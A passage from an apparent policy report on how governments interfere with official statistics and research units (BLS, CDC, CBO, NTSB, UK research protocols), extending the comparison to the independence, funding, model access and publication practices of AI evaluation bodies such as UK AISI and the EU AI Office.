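Some caution is still warranted because Wiatrowski was in charge for most of this period, and Matsumoto had been confirmed for only four months by early December. A more timid agency might also change in ways that are hard to see from outside. For example, staff might not propose a new series, or might drop a warning from a press release. Readers who know that a commissioner once lost her job over an unfavorable number may also trust a favorable one a little less, even if the staff compiled it honestly. Publishing unfavorable numbers is probably the best way for BLS to address that doubt.

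Early access has also led to premature disclosure by the White House. In January 2026, the night before BLS released the December jobs report, Trump posted a graphic from his confidential briefing. It showed that businesses had added 654,000 jobs since the previous January and that government had shed 181,000. The report showed that employers had added just 50,000 jobs in December. The post let the president choose the first comparison that people saw and gave traders who follow him market-moving information hours early, though it didn't alter any data. "When people give me things, I post them," he told reporters. The White House called the disclosure inadvertent and said that it was reviewing its procedures. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, noted that the law allows fines and jail for early disclosure, but that past offenders had mostly received light punishment.

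### Fewer staff and fewer answers

A government can also damage statistics without caring about any particular result. Much of the damage at BLS is of this kind, and some of it began long before 2025.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLS employees | 2,321 (fiscal 2024) | 1,846 (July 2026) | Pierson and colleagues |
| BLS budget in 2009 dollars | $597.2 million (2009), $492.8 million (2024) | $474.6 million (2026) | Pierson and colleagues |
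| Vacant BLS leadership posts, out of 36 | 13 (December 2025 report) | 12 (July 2026) | Pierson and colleagues |
| Response to the household survey | 65% (previous low, during the pandemic) | 64% (November 2025) | Pierson and colleagues |

About 85% of the BLS budget's loss of purchasing power since 2009 had happened by 2024, under presidents of both parties. But BLS lost a fifth of its employees in under two years, mostly through the Trump administration's government-wide cuts and buyouts. The administration also asked Congress to cut the BLS budget by 8% for 2026. Congress raised it by 0.6%, which was a small cut after inflation. For 2027 the administration has asked for a 5.7% cut and proposed moving BLS into the Commerce Department.

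In 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reduced the sample of prices behind the consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indices. Then a 43-day government shutdown stopped the household survey, so October 2025 became the first month in the agency's history without an unemployment rate. The Atlanta Fed's *More than missing data* (2026) notes that the gap also rules out year-on-year comparisons for October 2026, and that households seem to have become less willing to answer the survey since then.

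People were already becoming less willing to answer government surveys before a commissioner was dismissed in 2025. Conversable Economist's *Declining survey response and government data* (2026) reports a response rate of almost 90% for the household survey ten years ago. The American Statistical Association's latest report, which the association summarises in *Assessing and Monitoring the Health of Federal Statistics*, was published on 17 November 2026 and covers 42 surveys at ten agencies. Response to household surveys fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points a year from 2000 to 2013, and by 2.5 points a year from 2013 to 2023. The dismissal therefore didn't cause the faster decline. Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys* suggests that response fell because people are harder to reach, don't want to spend the time, and worry about privacy.

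Low response makes figures noisier, but the bigger danger is that people who don't answer differ from people who do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unemployment is 4% among people who answer and 6% among those who don't. The survey would report 4% whatever the response rate, but the true rate would be 4.2% if 90% of households responded and 4.7% if 64% did. Statisticians can correct for some of this by giving more weight to the kinds of household that respond least, but only for differences they know about.

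Strong legal protection from politicians doesn't guarantee reliable statistics. Britain's Office for National Statistics has a statutory board and a regulator, and it had ended ministers' early access to its figures. Response to its Labour Force Survey still fell to about 17% in 2023, and that October it suspended the survey's headline estimates, although no minister had tampered with them.

A wrong or missing number is weak evidence of interference. The direction of the errors is more useful, because political pressure would tend to produce errors that favour the government month after month, while there is no reason to expect this from falling survey response. Statistical agencies also publish their response rates, so outsiders can see the quality dropping. But falling response can also lead to large honest revisions, which are easier for a politician to call rigged and would make real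 manipulation easier to hide.

Public trust in federal statistics has fallen less than one might expect. In September 2026, 51% of American adults tended to trust them, compared with 55% in June 2025, a difference the American Statistical Association says isn't statistically significant. Its earlier report, *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025), put the June 2025 figure at 57% and found a drop to 52% by September 2025. The dismissal happened between those months, but so did plenty of other news about federal agencies. The poll is also small and has a low response rate. The American Statistical Association's *AmeriSpeak Panel Study of Perspectives on Federal Statistics* (2026) reports about 1,100 respondents a month and a response rate of 2% to 3%.

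### Cases that are harder to classify

In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from using "noise infusion" in published tables. This method makes small random changes to the numbers so that nobody can work out an individual's answers. The agencies may still protect privacy by merging categories or leaving cells blank.

Pierson and colleagues think the department's order on noise infusion undermines the Trust Regulation, which leaves such choices to the agency. There is a reasonable case against noise infusion, and some demographers have complained for years that it spoils data on small places. But the order counts as political control over method even if the method is defensible, and even though nobody has shown that the department wanted any particular figure to change. Outsiders know about the order because the department published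 it, and an instruction given by phone would have been harder to detect.

Data from the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual survey of households, then came out six weeks late, at the end of October 2026. The next batch would normally have been scheduled for December, but the Bureau's calendar listed it as "TBD", according to Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo*. Directive 3 covers only certain economic indicators, and the survey isn't one of them, so the Bureau has more freedom to delay its releases. Talking Points Memo traces the trouble to the privacy order, and the survey's longtime head has also left. The Bureau didn't respond to the outlet's questions. More than 100 groups had already complained to the commerce secretary in September, which they could do because they knew when the data were due.

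A report can also arrive on time with much less in it. The 2025 edition of *The Condition of Education* first came out in June 2025, a few days after its legal deadline and heavily cut, and a fuller version appeared only in spring 2026. The 2026 edition met the deadline, but Pierson and colleagues found that it also had fewer indicators than editions from before the cuts, especially on schools.

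## How freely can government research units publish?

Statistics agencies publish the same series every month, so outsiders notice when a number is missing. Government research units are more like AI evaluation institutes in that they choose many of their own topics, use judgement to reach their conclusions and often have no fixed release dates. How much the public hears from them depends largely on whether they need permission to publish.

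| Unit | Where it sits | What it may publish without permission |
|---|---|---|
| US Congressional Budget Office | Congress | Cost estimates for public bills, forecasts |
| UK Office for Budget Responsibility | At arm's length from the Treasury | Its official forecasts and its verdict on the government's fiscal targets |
| US National Transportation Safety Board | Outside the transport department since a 1974 Act | Causes of accidents, safety recommendations |
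| US Economic Research Service | Agriculture department | Its own research reports, but the department controls its budget and location |
| The CDC's weekly report | US health department | Until May 2020, whatever its editors accepted |
| Research teams in UK ministries | The ministry | Nothing, though a protocol tells the ministry to publish within 12 weeks |

### Units outside the ministry

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) works for the legislature, so the president has no say over what it publishes. By law it must estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves, so it can't skip a bill because the estimate would be awkward. In March 2017 it estimated that the Republican bill to replace Obamacare would leave 24 million more people uninsured by 2026. Republicans controlled both chambers and had picked CBO's director. That July some of them tried to abolish the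 division that writes the estimates, but the House rejected the proposal.

CBO has less protection from Congress, which sets its budget and can remove its director. CBO also keeps its estimate confidential when a committee asks about a proposal that isn't public yet. If the estimate is unfavorable, the committee can drop the proposal without outsiders learning that CBO made one.

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) works more closely with the ministry it assesses. The Act that set it up gives it complete discretion over how it does its job, but forbids it to consider what alternative policies would do. The chancellor can't rewrite its forecast, but in September 2022 the then chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced £45 billion of tax cuts without commissioning one, even though the OBR had offered. In 2024 Parliament passed an Act requiring the OBR to assess any large tax or spending package,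 even if the chancellor doesn't ask.

The OBR also relies on the Treasury for data. In October 2024 it reported that, before the March 2024 Budget, the Treasury had known about £9.5 billion of pressure on departments' spending and hadn't told the OBR. The OBR said it would have reached a materially different judgement with that information. It had a legal right to the figures, but it couldn't ask for something it didn't know existed. An AI evaluator with a contractual right to a developer's data would have the same difficulty.

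Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board in 1967 as part of the new Department of Transportation (Congressional Research Service, *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*). The department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines and runs air traffic control, so an honest account of a crash might blame the board's own department. Congress concluded that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" of other agencies (quoted in Union of Concerned Scientists, *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #61*), and the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 removed the board from the department.

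The US National Transportation Safety Board has used its freedom to publish. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the board reported that the aviation regulator's own data showed more than 15,000 close approaches between airliners and helicopters near the airport in a little over three years. The board can't order the regulator to change anything, but the transport secretary has to answer its recommendations within 90 days. The law also bars the White House from vetting the board's budget requests and testimony before Congress sees them.

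The 1974 Act gives the NTSB weaker protection from the president. According to the NTSB, the president nominates its five members for five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation. The law lets the president remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but in May 2025 Donald Trump dismissed the vice chair, Alvin Brown, before his term ended.

The board's investigators also rely heavily on experts from companies with a stake in the outcome, because those people know how the aircraft works. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* reports that some experts would rather the board drew on government laboratories and universities, to reduce the chance of bias. AI evaluators who need a developer's engineers to explain a model are in a similar position. But the NTSB can subpoena evidence, so a company can't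 stop an investigation by refusing to cooperate.

### Moving the Economic Research Service

The Economic Research Service is a unit of the US Department of Agriculture whose economists study subjects such as farm trade, food safety and the rural economy. In August 2018 the agriculture secretary, Sonny Perdue, announced plans to move most of it out of Washington and put it under the department's chief economist, who reports to the secretary's office. In June 2019 he chose Kansas City as the new location, and staff had until the end of September to decide whether to go.

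More than half of the ERS staff left. GAO's *Agency Relocations* (2022) found that ERS had about 150 permanent full-time staff in July 2020, compared with more than 300 in 2016. It published fewer research reports and journal articles in fiscal 2019 and 2020. But it kept up its outlook reports on farm markets, which officials told GAO they had prioritized because the law requires them. That requirement protected the outlook reports without anyone having to defend them, while the cuts fell on optional research, where a unit is more likely to find something unwelcome.

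The damage didn't last as long as some people expected. GAO found that by the end of September 2021, the number of research reports was back to about its earlier level and ERS had 168 economists, three more than in 2018. In KCUR's *These research agencies still haven't recovered after they were forced to move* (2021), Kitty Smith Evans, who had run ERS under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, said that it could no longer do its job. Its staff had become much less experienced. The share who had worked there for more than two years fell from 84% before the move to 34% by 2021. The number of reports doesn't show whether newcomers chose safer topics than their predecessors would have.

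Perdue's motive is disputed. The department said it wanted to recruit good staff, be closer to farmers and save money. GAO's *Evidence-Based Policy Making* (2022) found that the choice of Kansas City wasn't fully consistent with an evidence-based approach, and Agri-Pulse's *GAO*, a news story about that review, reports that the savings estimate of nearly $300 million didn't account for the large staff losses that followed. The nutrition scholar Marion Nestle argues in Food Politics' *GAO says moving USDA's ERS to Kansas was not such a great idea* that the real aim was to destroy a unit whose findings were inconvenient. Mick Mulvaney, then acting White House chief of staff, lent her argument some support in August 2019, when he told a Republican audience that moving federal workers out of Washington was a wonderful way to streamline government because they quit.

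Mulvaney's remark is good evidence that the White House welcomed the departures, but he didn't mention particular studies. Perdue may have wanted a smaller unit and not cared what it published. Either way, he could halve its staff using ordinary management powers, without interfering with any of its reports.

### Political pressure on the CDC's weekly report

Scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publish much of their urgent work in the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report* (MMWR). Before the pandemic, nobody outside the agency saw or helped edit drafts. Anne Schuchat, then the CDC's second-in-command, called this a firewall, but it rested on long-standing practice, and the health secretary was able to get past it by making a phone call.

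The Democratic staff of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis reported in October 2022 that the health secretary, Alex Azar, had been unhappy with a May 2020 MMWR article because it didn't conclude that the government had done everything it could about the virus. Two CDC officials said he threatened to have his department take over approval of MMWR articles. According to the staff's report, the CDC then began sending summaries of forthcoming articles to political appointees, including the department's chief spokesman, Michael Caputo, and his adviser Paul Alexander.

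Over the following months appointees tried to change, rebut or delay at least 19 CDC reports, and the subcommittee found that they succeeded with at least five. Some of the results were small:

- The CDC changed the title of a report on how the virus first spread in the United States so that it began "Evidence of Limited Early Spread". It refused to add the praise for the administration that Alexander wanted.
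- Caputo held up an alert to doctors about a dangerous syndrome in children for a day.
- A report on an outbreak at a Georgia summer camp came out two days late, about fifteen minutes after the CDC's director, Robert Redfield, had finished testifying to Congress. Its editors had also removed an opening reference to schools.

A report on hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump had promoted for COVID-19, was a more serious case. It showed that prescriptions had risen 80-fold in a year, despite a lack of evidence that the drug worked. The CDC had scheduled it for 30 June but didn't publish it until 4 September. Alexander had asked Caputo whether this was the article they were "shelving", though the subcommittee doesn't quote an order to delay it.

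In August, Alexander demanded that the CDC stop all MMWR reports until he could read and edit them. The CDC didn't comply, but he stayed on the distribution list until two days after a *Politico* reporter asked the department about him in September.

Republicans on the subcommittee interpreted the same evidence very differently. The House Oversight Committee's *Select Subcommittee Witness Confirms No Politicization of CDC Scientific Publications* (2020) quotes Charlotte Kent, the MMWR's editor-in-chief, who testified that external forces hadn't delayed any report and that she had protected its scientific integrity. PBS's *House panel alleges Trump officials attacked CDC reports about coronavirus spread* reported that the health department also denied any political interference.

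Kent's testimony deserves weight because she was defending her own journal and had little reason to protect Caputo. Her testimony is consistent with the summer camp delay if "external" excludes Redfield, who requested the delay, but he was himself a political appointee. The documents show that pressure mostly failed to change the science but sometimes changed the title, framing or publication date, without readers being able to tell at the time.

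In 2026 Jay Bhattacharya, who was running the CDC temporarily, delayed a study that the agency's journal, the MMWR, was due to publish on 19 March. The study found that COVID-19 vaccines had cut hospital visits among healthy adults by about half that winter. Bhattacharya had concerns about its method, and the MMWR never published it. The health department said that the editors had turned it down. The Washington Post's *CDC won't publish report showing covid shots cut likelihood of hospital visits* reports that people familiar with the review disputed this and said the study had already passed scientific review.

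The objection had some basis, since the study used a standard design with known weaknesses. But a week earlier the MMWR had published a flu vaccine study that used the same design. The department said that Bhattacharya hadn't been in a position to review that study and would have objected to it too. Stobbe (2026) reports in *COVID-19 vaccine study that was blocked from CDC journal is published elsewhere* that the blocked study came out in *JAMA Network Open* in June. The findings reached readers three months late, and only because insiders talked to reporters and an outside journal took the paper.

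### Britain's publication protocol

Researchers in British ministries work under a publication protocol from Government Social Research, the civil service's professional body for social researchers. It requires departments to publish their social research promptly, normally within 12 weeks of agreeing the final version. The current edition adds that they should release research protocols and analysis plans in advance. *Publishing research and analysis in government* (2015), the previous edition, said that nobody should have an opportunity, or appear to have one, to alter, withhold or delay findings for political reasons.

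The 2015 text also gave departments wide discretion over what to publish and when. They could time a release to coincide with a minister's announcement, and they could withhold work they judged to be of poor quality or not in the public interest to publish. The text didn't cover briefings for ministers or analysis of how different policy options might turn out. Since the 12 weeks begin only when the department agrees the final draft, a department can postpone the deadline indefinitely by asking for more revisions. The protocol doesn't bind agencies or arm's-length bodies, and a technical test of an AI model may not count as social research.

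The Treasury minister John Glen described a purely internal process when an MP asked what happens after a breach (Glen, 2022, *Government*). The department records the reason for the delay, and senior analysts can refer repeated or serious delays to a civil service board. The department that commissioned the work remains responsible for publishing it, as another minister told the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, *Government-commissioned Research Debate*, 2017). The Office for Statistics Regulation (2025) applies its standards to ministers' public use of research and economic modelling as well as statistics. It can criticise a minister who quotes an unpublished study, but this does not help when ministers never mention the study.

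In 2019 the Department for Work and Pensions hired NatCen, a research institute, to study how disabled people used their benefits. NatCen delivered its final report on 16 September 2020, but the work and pensions secretary, Thérèse Coffey, repeatedly refused to publish it, according to *MPs to forcibly publish report on benefits system* (Markson, 2022). The magazine Big Issue reported that the reason given was "protecting a private space for policy development".

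In December 2021 Stephen Timms, chair of the Commons committee that oversees the department, gave Coffey a final chance to publish (Timms, 2021, *Publication of commissioned research about disability benefits*). She didn't take it, so the committee ordered NatCen to hand over the report (Timms, 2022). The committee published it on 3 February 2022, 72 weeks after NatCen had delivered it (Work and Pensions Committee, 2022, *Government-commissioned research*). The committee succeeded because an outside contractor had a copy. Select committees can't compel ministers in the same way, so a study by the department's own staff might still be unpublished.

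Nobody knows how common such cases are. In 2016 Sir Stephen Sedley, a retired appeal judge, investigated missing government research for the charity Sense about Science. Only four of the 24 departments he asked could list the studies they had commissioned and published, according to Times Higher Education's *Publish research promptly, not when it suits you, ministers told*. A summary of his inquiry at APO, a policy research library, says departments had manipulated publication to suit political concerns, but poor records hid the extent of it. Rutter, in *Cock-up, not conspiracy, conceals evidence for policy*, attributes most of what he found to disorganisation. She is probably right, but disorganisation also makes it harder to tell when an official has lost a report on purpose.

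### Scientific integrity policies in the United States

American agencies have scientific integrity policies, which govern how they treat their scientists and findings. Most of these policies go back to a 2009 memo from Barack Obama. Joe Biden had the agencies strengthen them, and in 2023 the White House issued a model policy that banned political interference and required each agency to appoint an official to handle complaints.

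In May 2025 Trump replaced this approach with an executive order called "Restoring Gold Standard Science". Few scientists would object to its call for research that is reproducible, open about uncertainty and subject to unbiased peer review. But the order also required agencies to return to the policies of 19 January 2021 until they had written new ones, and put a political appointee in each agency in charge of handling alleged violations. Thousands of scientists signed an open letter against it, largely because an appointee could use the standards to discredit findings he disliked.

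The policies that the order restored had been in force during the 2020 dispute at the CDC but had helped little. GAO reported in April 2022 that the CDC and three other health agencies had no procedures for reporting political interference. Some employees told GAO that they hadn't reported what they believed was interference because they feared retaliation or didn't know how.

An agency can use such a policy to discipline a scientist who fabricates data, but it is much harder to use one against the head of the agency, who is responsible for enforcing it. The presidential orders behind the policies state that they create no rights enforceable in court, and a later president can withdraw the orders. When Trump issued his order, Congress had not passed any of the bills to write scientific integrity rules into law.

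### The case for ministerial control

Ministers have good arguments for controlling the research they pay for. Voters can remove a minister but not an economist. A unit that publishes whatever it likes, with public money and the authority of the state, can push policy in a direction nobody voted for, and the minister will get the blame if its work is wrong.

That is a reason for an elected politician to oversee the unit, but it needn't be the minister whose policies the research might embarrass. CBO, for example, answers to Congress. In the NatCen case, Coffey used her control to keep research from the MPs who were supposed to hold her to account. Ministers can also dispute research in public. Alexander drafted articles rebutting CDC reports, and if Azar had published one under his own name, readers could have compared it with the report and made up their minds, which they can't do when someone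 quietly changes a title. Bhattacharya could likewise have set out his doubts about method in a note beside the vaccine study.

The argument from secrecy is stronger. Officials won't give frank advice if they expect it to become public, and some findings can move markets or help criminals. The OBR has to keep its forecast secret until the chancellor has spoken. In November 2025 it put one online by mistake shortly before the Budget speech, and its chair, Richard Hughes, resigned within days. But its secrecy ends on a known date. The NTSB must keep cockpit recordings private, but it publishes transcripts of the relevant parts. Both bodies protect the sensitive material and still publish the findings. Coffey's "private space" had no end date and covered interviews with benefit claimants, which are different from officials' advice to a minister.

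The strongest argument for letting departments direct research is that they shouldn't have to fund studies nobody needs. The UK Government's *Government Functional Standard GovS 010 Analysis* tells civil servants to align their analysis with government policy. Even independent units accept some direction, since CBO gives priority to requests from committees. Ministers can set the agenda without controlling the results, and that seems a fair division for most research.

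But setting the agenda can also be a way to avoid results. In September 2025 USDA ended the annual report in which ERS measured how many American households struggle to afford food. It called the work redundant, costly and politicised. A few months earlier Congress had passed large cuts to food aid, and later editions would have helped show their effect. The department may have thought the report was a waste of money. Unlike the NatCen study, the cancelled editions can't be recovered by a committee or published by another journal, because nobody will have written them.

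## How independent are the state evaluation institutes outside the United States?

UK AISI is a team of civil servants in a government department. No Act of Parliament sets out its duties, so ministers can move it, change its remit or close it without passing a law. Since 2025, they have changed its remit and moved it to another department.

### Who runs UK AISI and who pays for it

The institute opened inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which also promoted the AI industry. From August 2025 one DSIT official, Oliver Ilott, oversaw both the institute and the promotion work. His UK government biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, lists "AI opportunities" next to the institute among his responsibilities. Ilott knew the institute's work well because he had been its founding director, but if a test result had threatened a deal with a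 developer, he would have been responsible for both.

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the Cabinet Office also leads the civil service's adoption of AI, and a new taskforce alongside it will pursue opportunities for growth from AI. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also holds a post in the business department. The move brought the institute closer to the prime minister but did not separate it from people whose job is to promote AI.

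The move also took time. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that breaking up DSIT would create uncertainty and weaken focus. According to Computer Weekly, Lionel Tarassenko told the House of Lords that a new organisation needs about 12 months to get going, which he equated to three generations of frontier models.

In November 2024 institute leaders Ilott and Leung wrote in *Our First Year* that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they called critical to giving it "the power and independence required". Ministers sounded less keen by July 2025, when Clark (2025), asked in *AI Security Institute* whether the institute would get statutory powers, replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported in September 2026 that the expected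 AI bill still hadn't appeared. Narayan promised in October to legislate "wherever necessary", but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* that his plans contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers.

No law gives MPs the kind of veto over the institute's director that the Treasury Committee has over the head of the OBR. Adam Beaumont, the interim director who followed Ilott, came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and returned there in August 2026. His successor is Henry de Zoete, whose appointment UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported without mentioning a competition for the post.

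De Zoete has worked mostly for Conservatives. He advised Michael Gove when Gove was education secretary, and was digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the EU (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). A Labour government gave him the job, so party patronage probably doesn't explain the appointment. It may be more relevant that he had joined DSIT in March 2026 as its adviser on AI and investment.

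Some of the institute's senior staff have close ties to government or to the companies it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI, and since August 2025 she has also been the prime minister's AI adviser, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported. Such an institute would be hard to staff without people from the big developers, but the UK government also planned in 2023 for companies to lend it employees, and its founding paper for the institute set no rules on whose models those employees could test.

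In 2023 the government promised to fund the institute every year until the end of the decade, as long as it could show it still needed the money. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts the annual budget at about £66 million. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. So ministers haven't cut the institute's funding over alarming findings. The institute might instead have some reason to find more risks, if its budget grows with public worry.

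### The change of name and remit in 2025

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told Parliament ten days later that the new name better reflected the priorities its staff had "always focused on".

In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee on the same day, Kyle said the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He thought the public expected this of such a body. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, because his department was already dealing with those through its work on AI assurance and a competition for ways to reduce bias.

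Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change". That is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which listed societal impacts, including biased outputs and systemic discrimination, as one of four areas for early testing. The programmes Kyle named instead were not set up to test frontier models. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*) that it was unclear whether anyone still planned to address these harms. He told Fortune (2025) that he took the change as a sign that the government no longer saw bias as a priority.

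Some of the early worries proved exaggerated. Fortune asked the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, why it no longer focused on AI getting out of control, but in his letter later that month Kyle still warned that risks might come from the models themselves. The institute also kept studying a societal question, whether chatbots can change people's political views.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, worried about the British institute's new closeness to the military. AI Now's chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), warned that superficial testing "under the banner of security" could clear AI systems for defence work before they were ready. She wanted evaluation to be "insulated from industry partnerships". But the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had celebrated an agreement with Anthropic to help the economy grow in the same press release that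 announced the institute's new name, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

Nothing suggests that Anthropic got easier tests as a result. More than a year later, the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. But the press release hurt the institute's independence in appearance, the standard that GAO asks auditors to meet.

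Kyle also wrote in his letter that he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from, whether open or closed. That order was sensible and public, but a minister could use the same authority to tell the institute not to test a company's model, and would not have to put that in a letter to MPs.

### How UK AISI gets its models

Before the institute opened, the prime minister announced that leading developers had pledged to give its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, priority access to their systems. The government hoped they would extend this access to the institute. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four biggest developers still hadn't let the institute test their new models before release. Relations then improved, and by November the institute had tested 16 models, some of them already public, and was working with OpenAI,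 Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

In September 2026 the institute lost some of that access, apparently for reasons unrelated to anything it had published. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first, and told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the British until American officials had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* quotes a US official's explanation that "they're American companies". Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the official also said the White House wanted time to secure American systems.

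The institute had regained access by October. Narayan said it was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he didn't name them all. He added that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

A foreign government can therefore restrict the institute's access even when the developer and British ministers both want the tests. A British law might not help much. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would struggle to secure access to an unreleased model on an American server if the US government objected.

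The public knows little about the agreements. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. The government has published broad memoranda with several developers, but not the terms on which the institute tests their models. Outsiders therefore can't check how much notice the institute gets, which version of a model it receives, or whether the developer can ask for changes to a report. No developer is known to have ended the institute's access because of a bad result, but one could do so without breaking any public commitment.

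### What UK AISI publishes

Ilott and Leung wrote that the institute's tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe. This makes it harder for a company to advertise a test as official approval. They also wrote that the institute can't publish all its results because many contain sensitive material.

One compromise the UK's AI Safety Institute has made is to publish results without naming the models. In May 2024 it released findings on five models, identified only by colours. Readers learned that the safeguards on leading models were weak but could not tell which developer's were weakest, so no developer had to account publicly for its own result.

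The institute also doesn't publish a full list of the models it tests. In January 2026 an MP asked whether it had received early access to the latest models from four developers. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on this, for commercial and security reasons. As in the worked example, a developer with a bad result can then hope people will assume nobody tested its model.

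The government does sometimes disclose which models the institute tests, however. When the press reported that the institute was losing access, de Zoete told MPs that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and Narayan named Gemini 4 Argon a few weeks later. The government may have had security reasons to keep quiet in January that no longer applied in the autumn. But it has shown that it can name a model under test when the news is helpful, which weakens the case for never publishing a list.

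It is also unclear who decides whether a report is published. In 2023 the government said only that the institute would share its findings "appropriately". The founding paper doesn't name who clears reports, set a deadline, or cover what happens if a minister objects. The 12-week rule for government social research probably doesn't apply. Anyone can request a report under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act has exemptions for national security and commercial interests, the two reasons Narayan gave.

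The institute shares its findings with the developer before the public learns of them, and the developer tries to fix the problems and reports back. This is good for safety, since publishing a working attack on a live model would help criminals, but it also gives the company time to prepare its answer and perhaps to argue for gentler wording. The UK government describes the tests as independent and says that the findings also go to national security partners and other countries. The public can't tell from this whether any of these recipients can change a report.

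MPs have also had trouble getting answers. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, complained that a July 2026 request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne 2026). The institute was changing both its department and its director that summer, so the delay may have been due to disorganisation. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments from developers were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, Science, Innovation and Technology Committee 2026).

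### The EU AI Office

The EU's AI Office has the legal power that UK AISI lacks. It is part of the European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, and it applies the AI Act of 2024 to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026.

The office normally starts by demanding documents and information from the developer. If those don't show whether the company is obeying the law, or if the office wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, it can evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of national representatives. The Commission can demand access to the model through a software interface or deeper technical access, including to the source code, and it can appoint outside experts to test it. If testing reveals a serious risk, the Commission can order the developer to reduce the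 risk, restrict the model or take it off the market.

The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The EU courts can review the fine.

These powers are less certain before a model reaches the European market, which is when UK AISI does some of its most useful work. A developer could also release a model in the United States and keep it out of Europe. The Act lets the Commission compel access, but it doesn't require the Commission to publish its findings and it protects trade secrets, so results could still be withheld.

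A scientific panel of up to 60 outside experts advises the AI Office. Its members must be independent of AI developers, publish their interests and take instructions from nobody. If they suspect that a model poses a serious risk, they can send the office a formal warning called a qualified alert. This lets people outside the Commission put an awkward subject on its agenda, which nobody outside the British government has a legal right to do at UK AISI.

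However, the panel can't force a test. After an alert, the Commission "may" use its powers but doesn't have to. The Commission also chooses the panel's members. An expert who thought the Commission was ignoring a danger would need to persuade officials or find another legal way to raise the alarm without breaking the panel's confidentiality rules.

The same office also has the job of helping the European AI industry. Its separate units for safety, compliance and innovation are all under one head, and the Commission openly wants Europe to catch up with the United States and China. A harsh finding about a European developer would hurt a company the Commission is trying to help, while one about an American developer could start a trade dispute, since Donald Trump has threatened tariffs over European digital rules. Officials might treat a European company too gently or an American one too harshly,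 and it would be difficult to tell from a single decision which pressure had influenced it.

Combining the jobs makes sense for some good reasons. Inspectors learn a lot about how a model works, and a regulator that had to get its evidence from another body would be slower. The Commission has also investigated and fined companies under EU competition law for decades, and the courts have struck down some of its decisions. But courts can review only decisions the Commission has taken, so they will rarely hear a case about a model that officials chose not to test.

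### France, Singapore, Canada and Japan

| Body | Where it sits | Can it legally demand a model? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | The Cabinet Office | No |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | Yes, since August 2026 |
| France's INESIA | Across four existing public bodies | No |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Nanyang Technological University | No |
| Canada's AI Safety Institute | The industry ministry | No |
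| Japan's AI Safety Institute | A public agency for information technology | No |

France's institute, INESIA, is not a separate legal entity. It was set up in January 2025 and coordinates the state's cybersecurity agency, a computer science institute, the national measurement laboratory and a team that advises regulators on digital platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's directorate for business steer it jointly. The government could easily close INESIA, but its four members have their own budgets and staff, so the state would keep most of the expertise.

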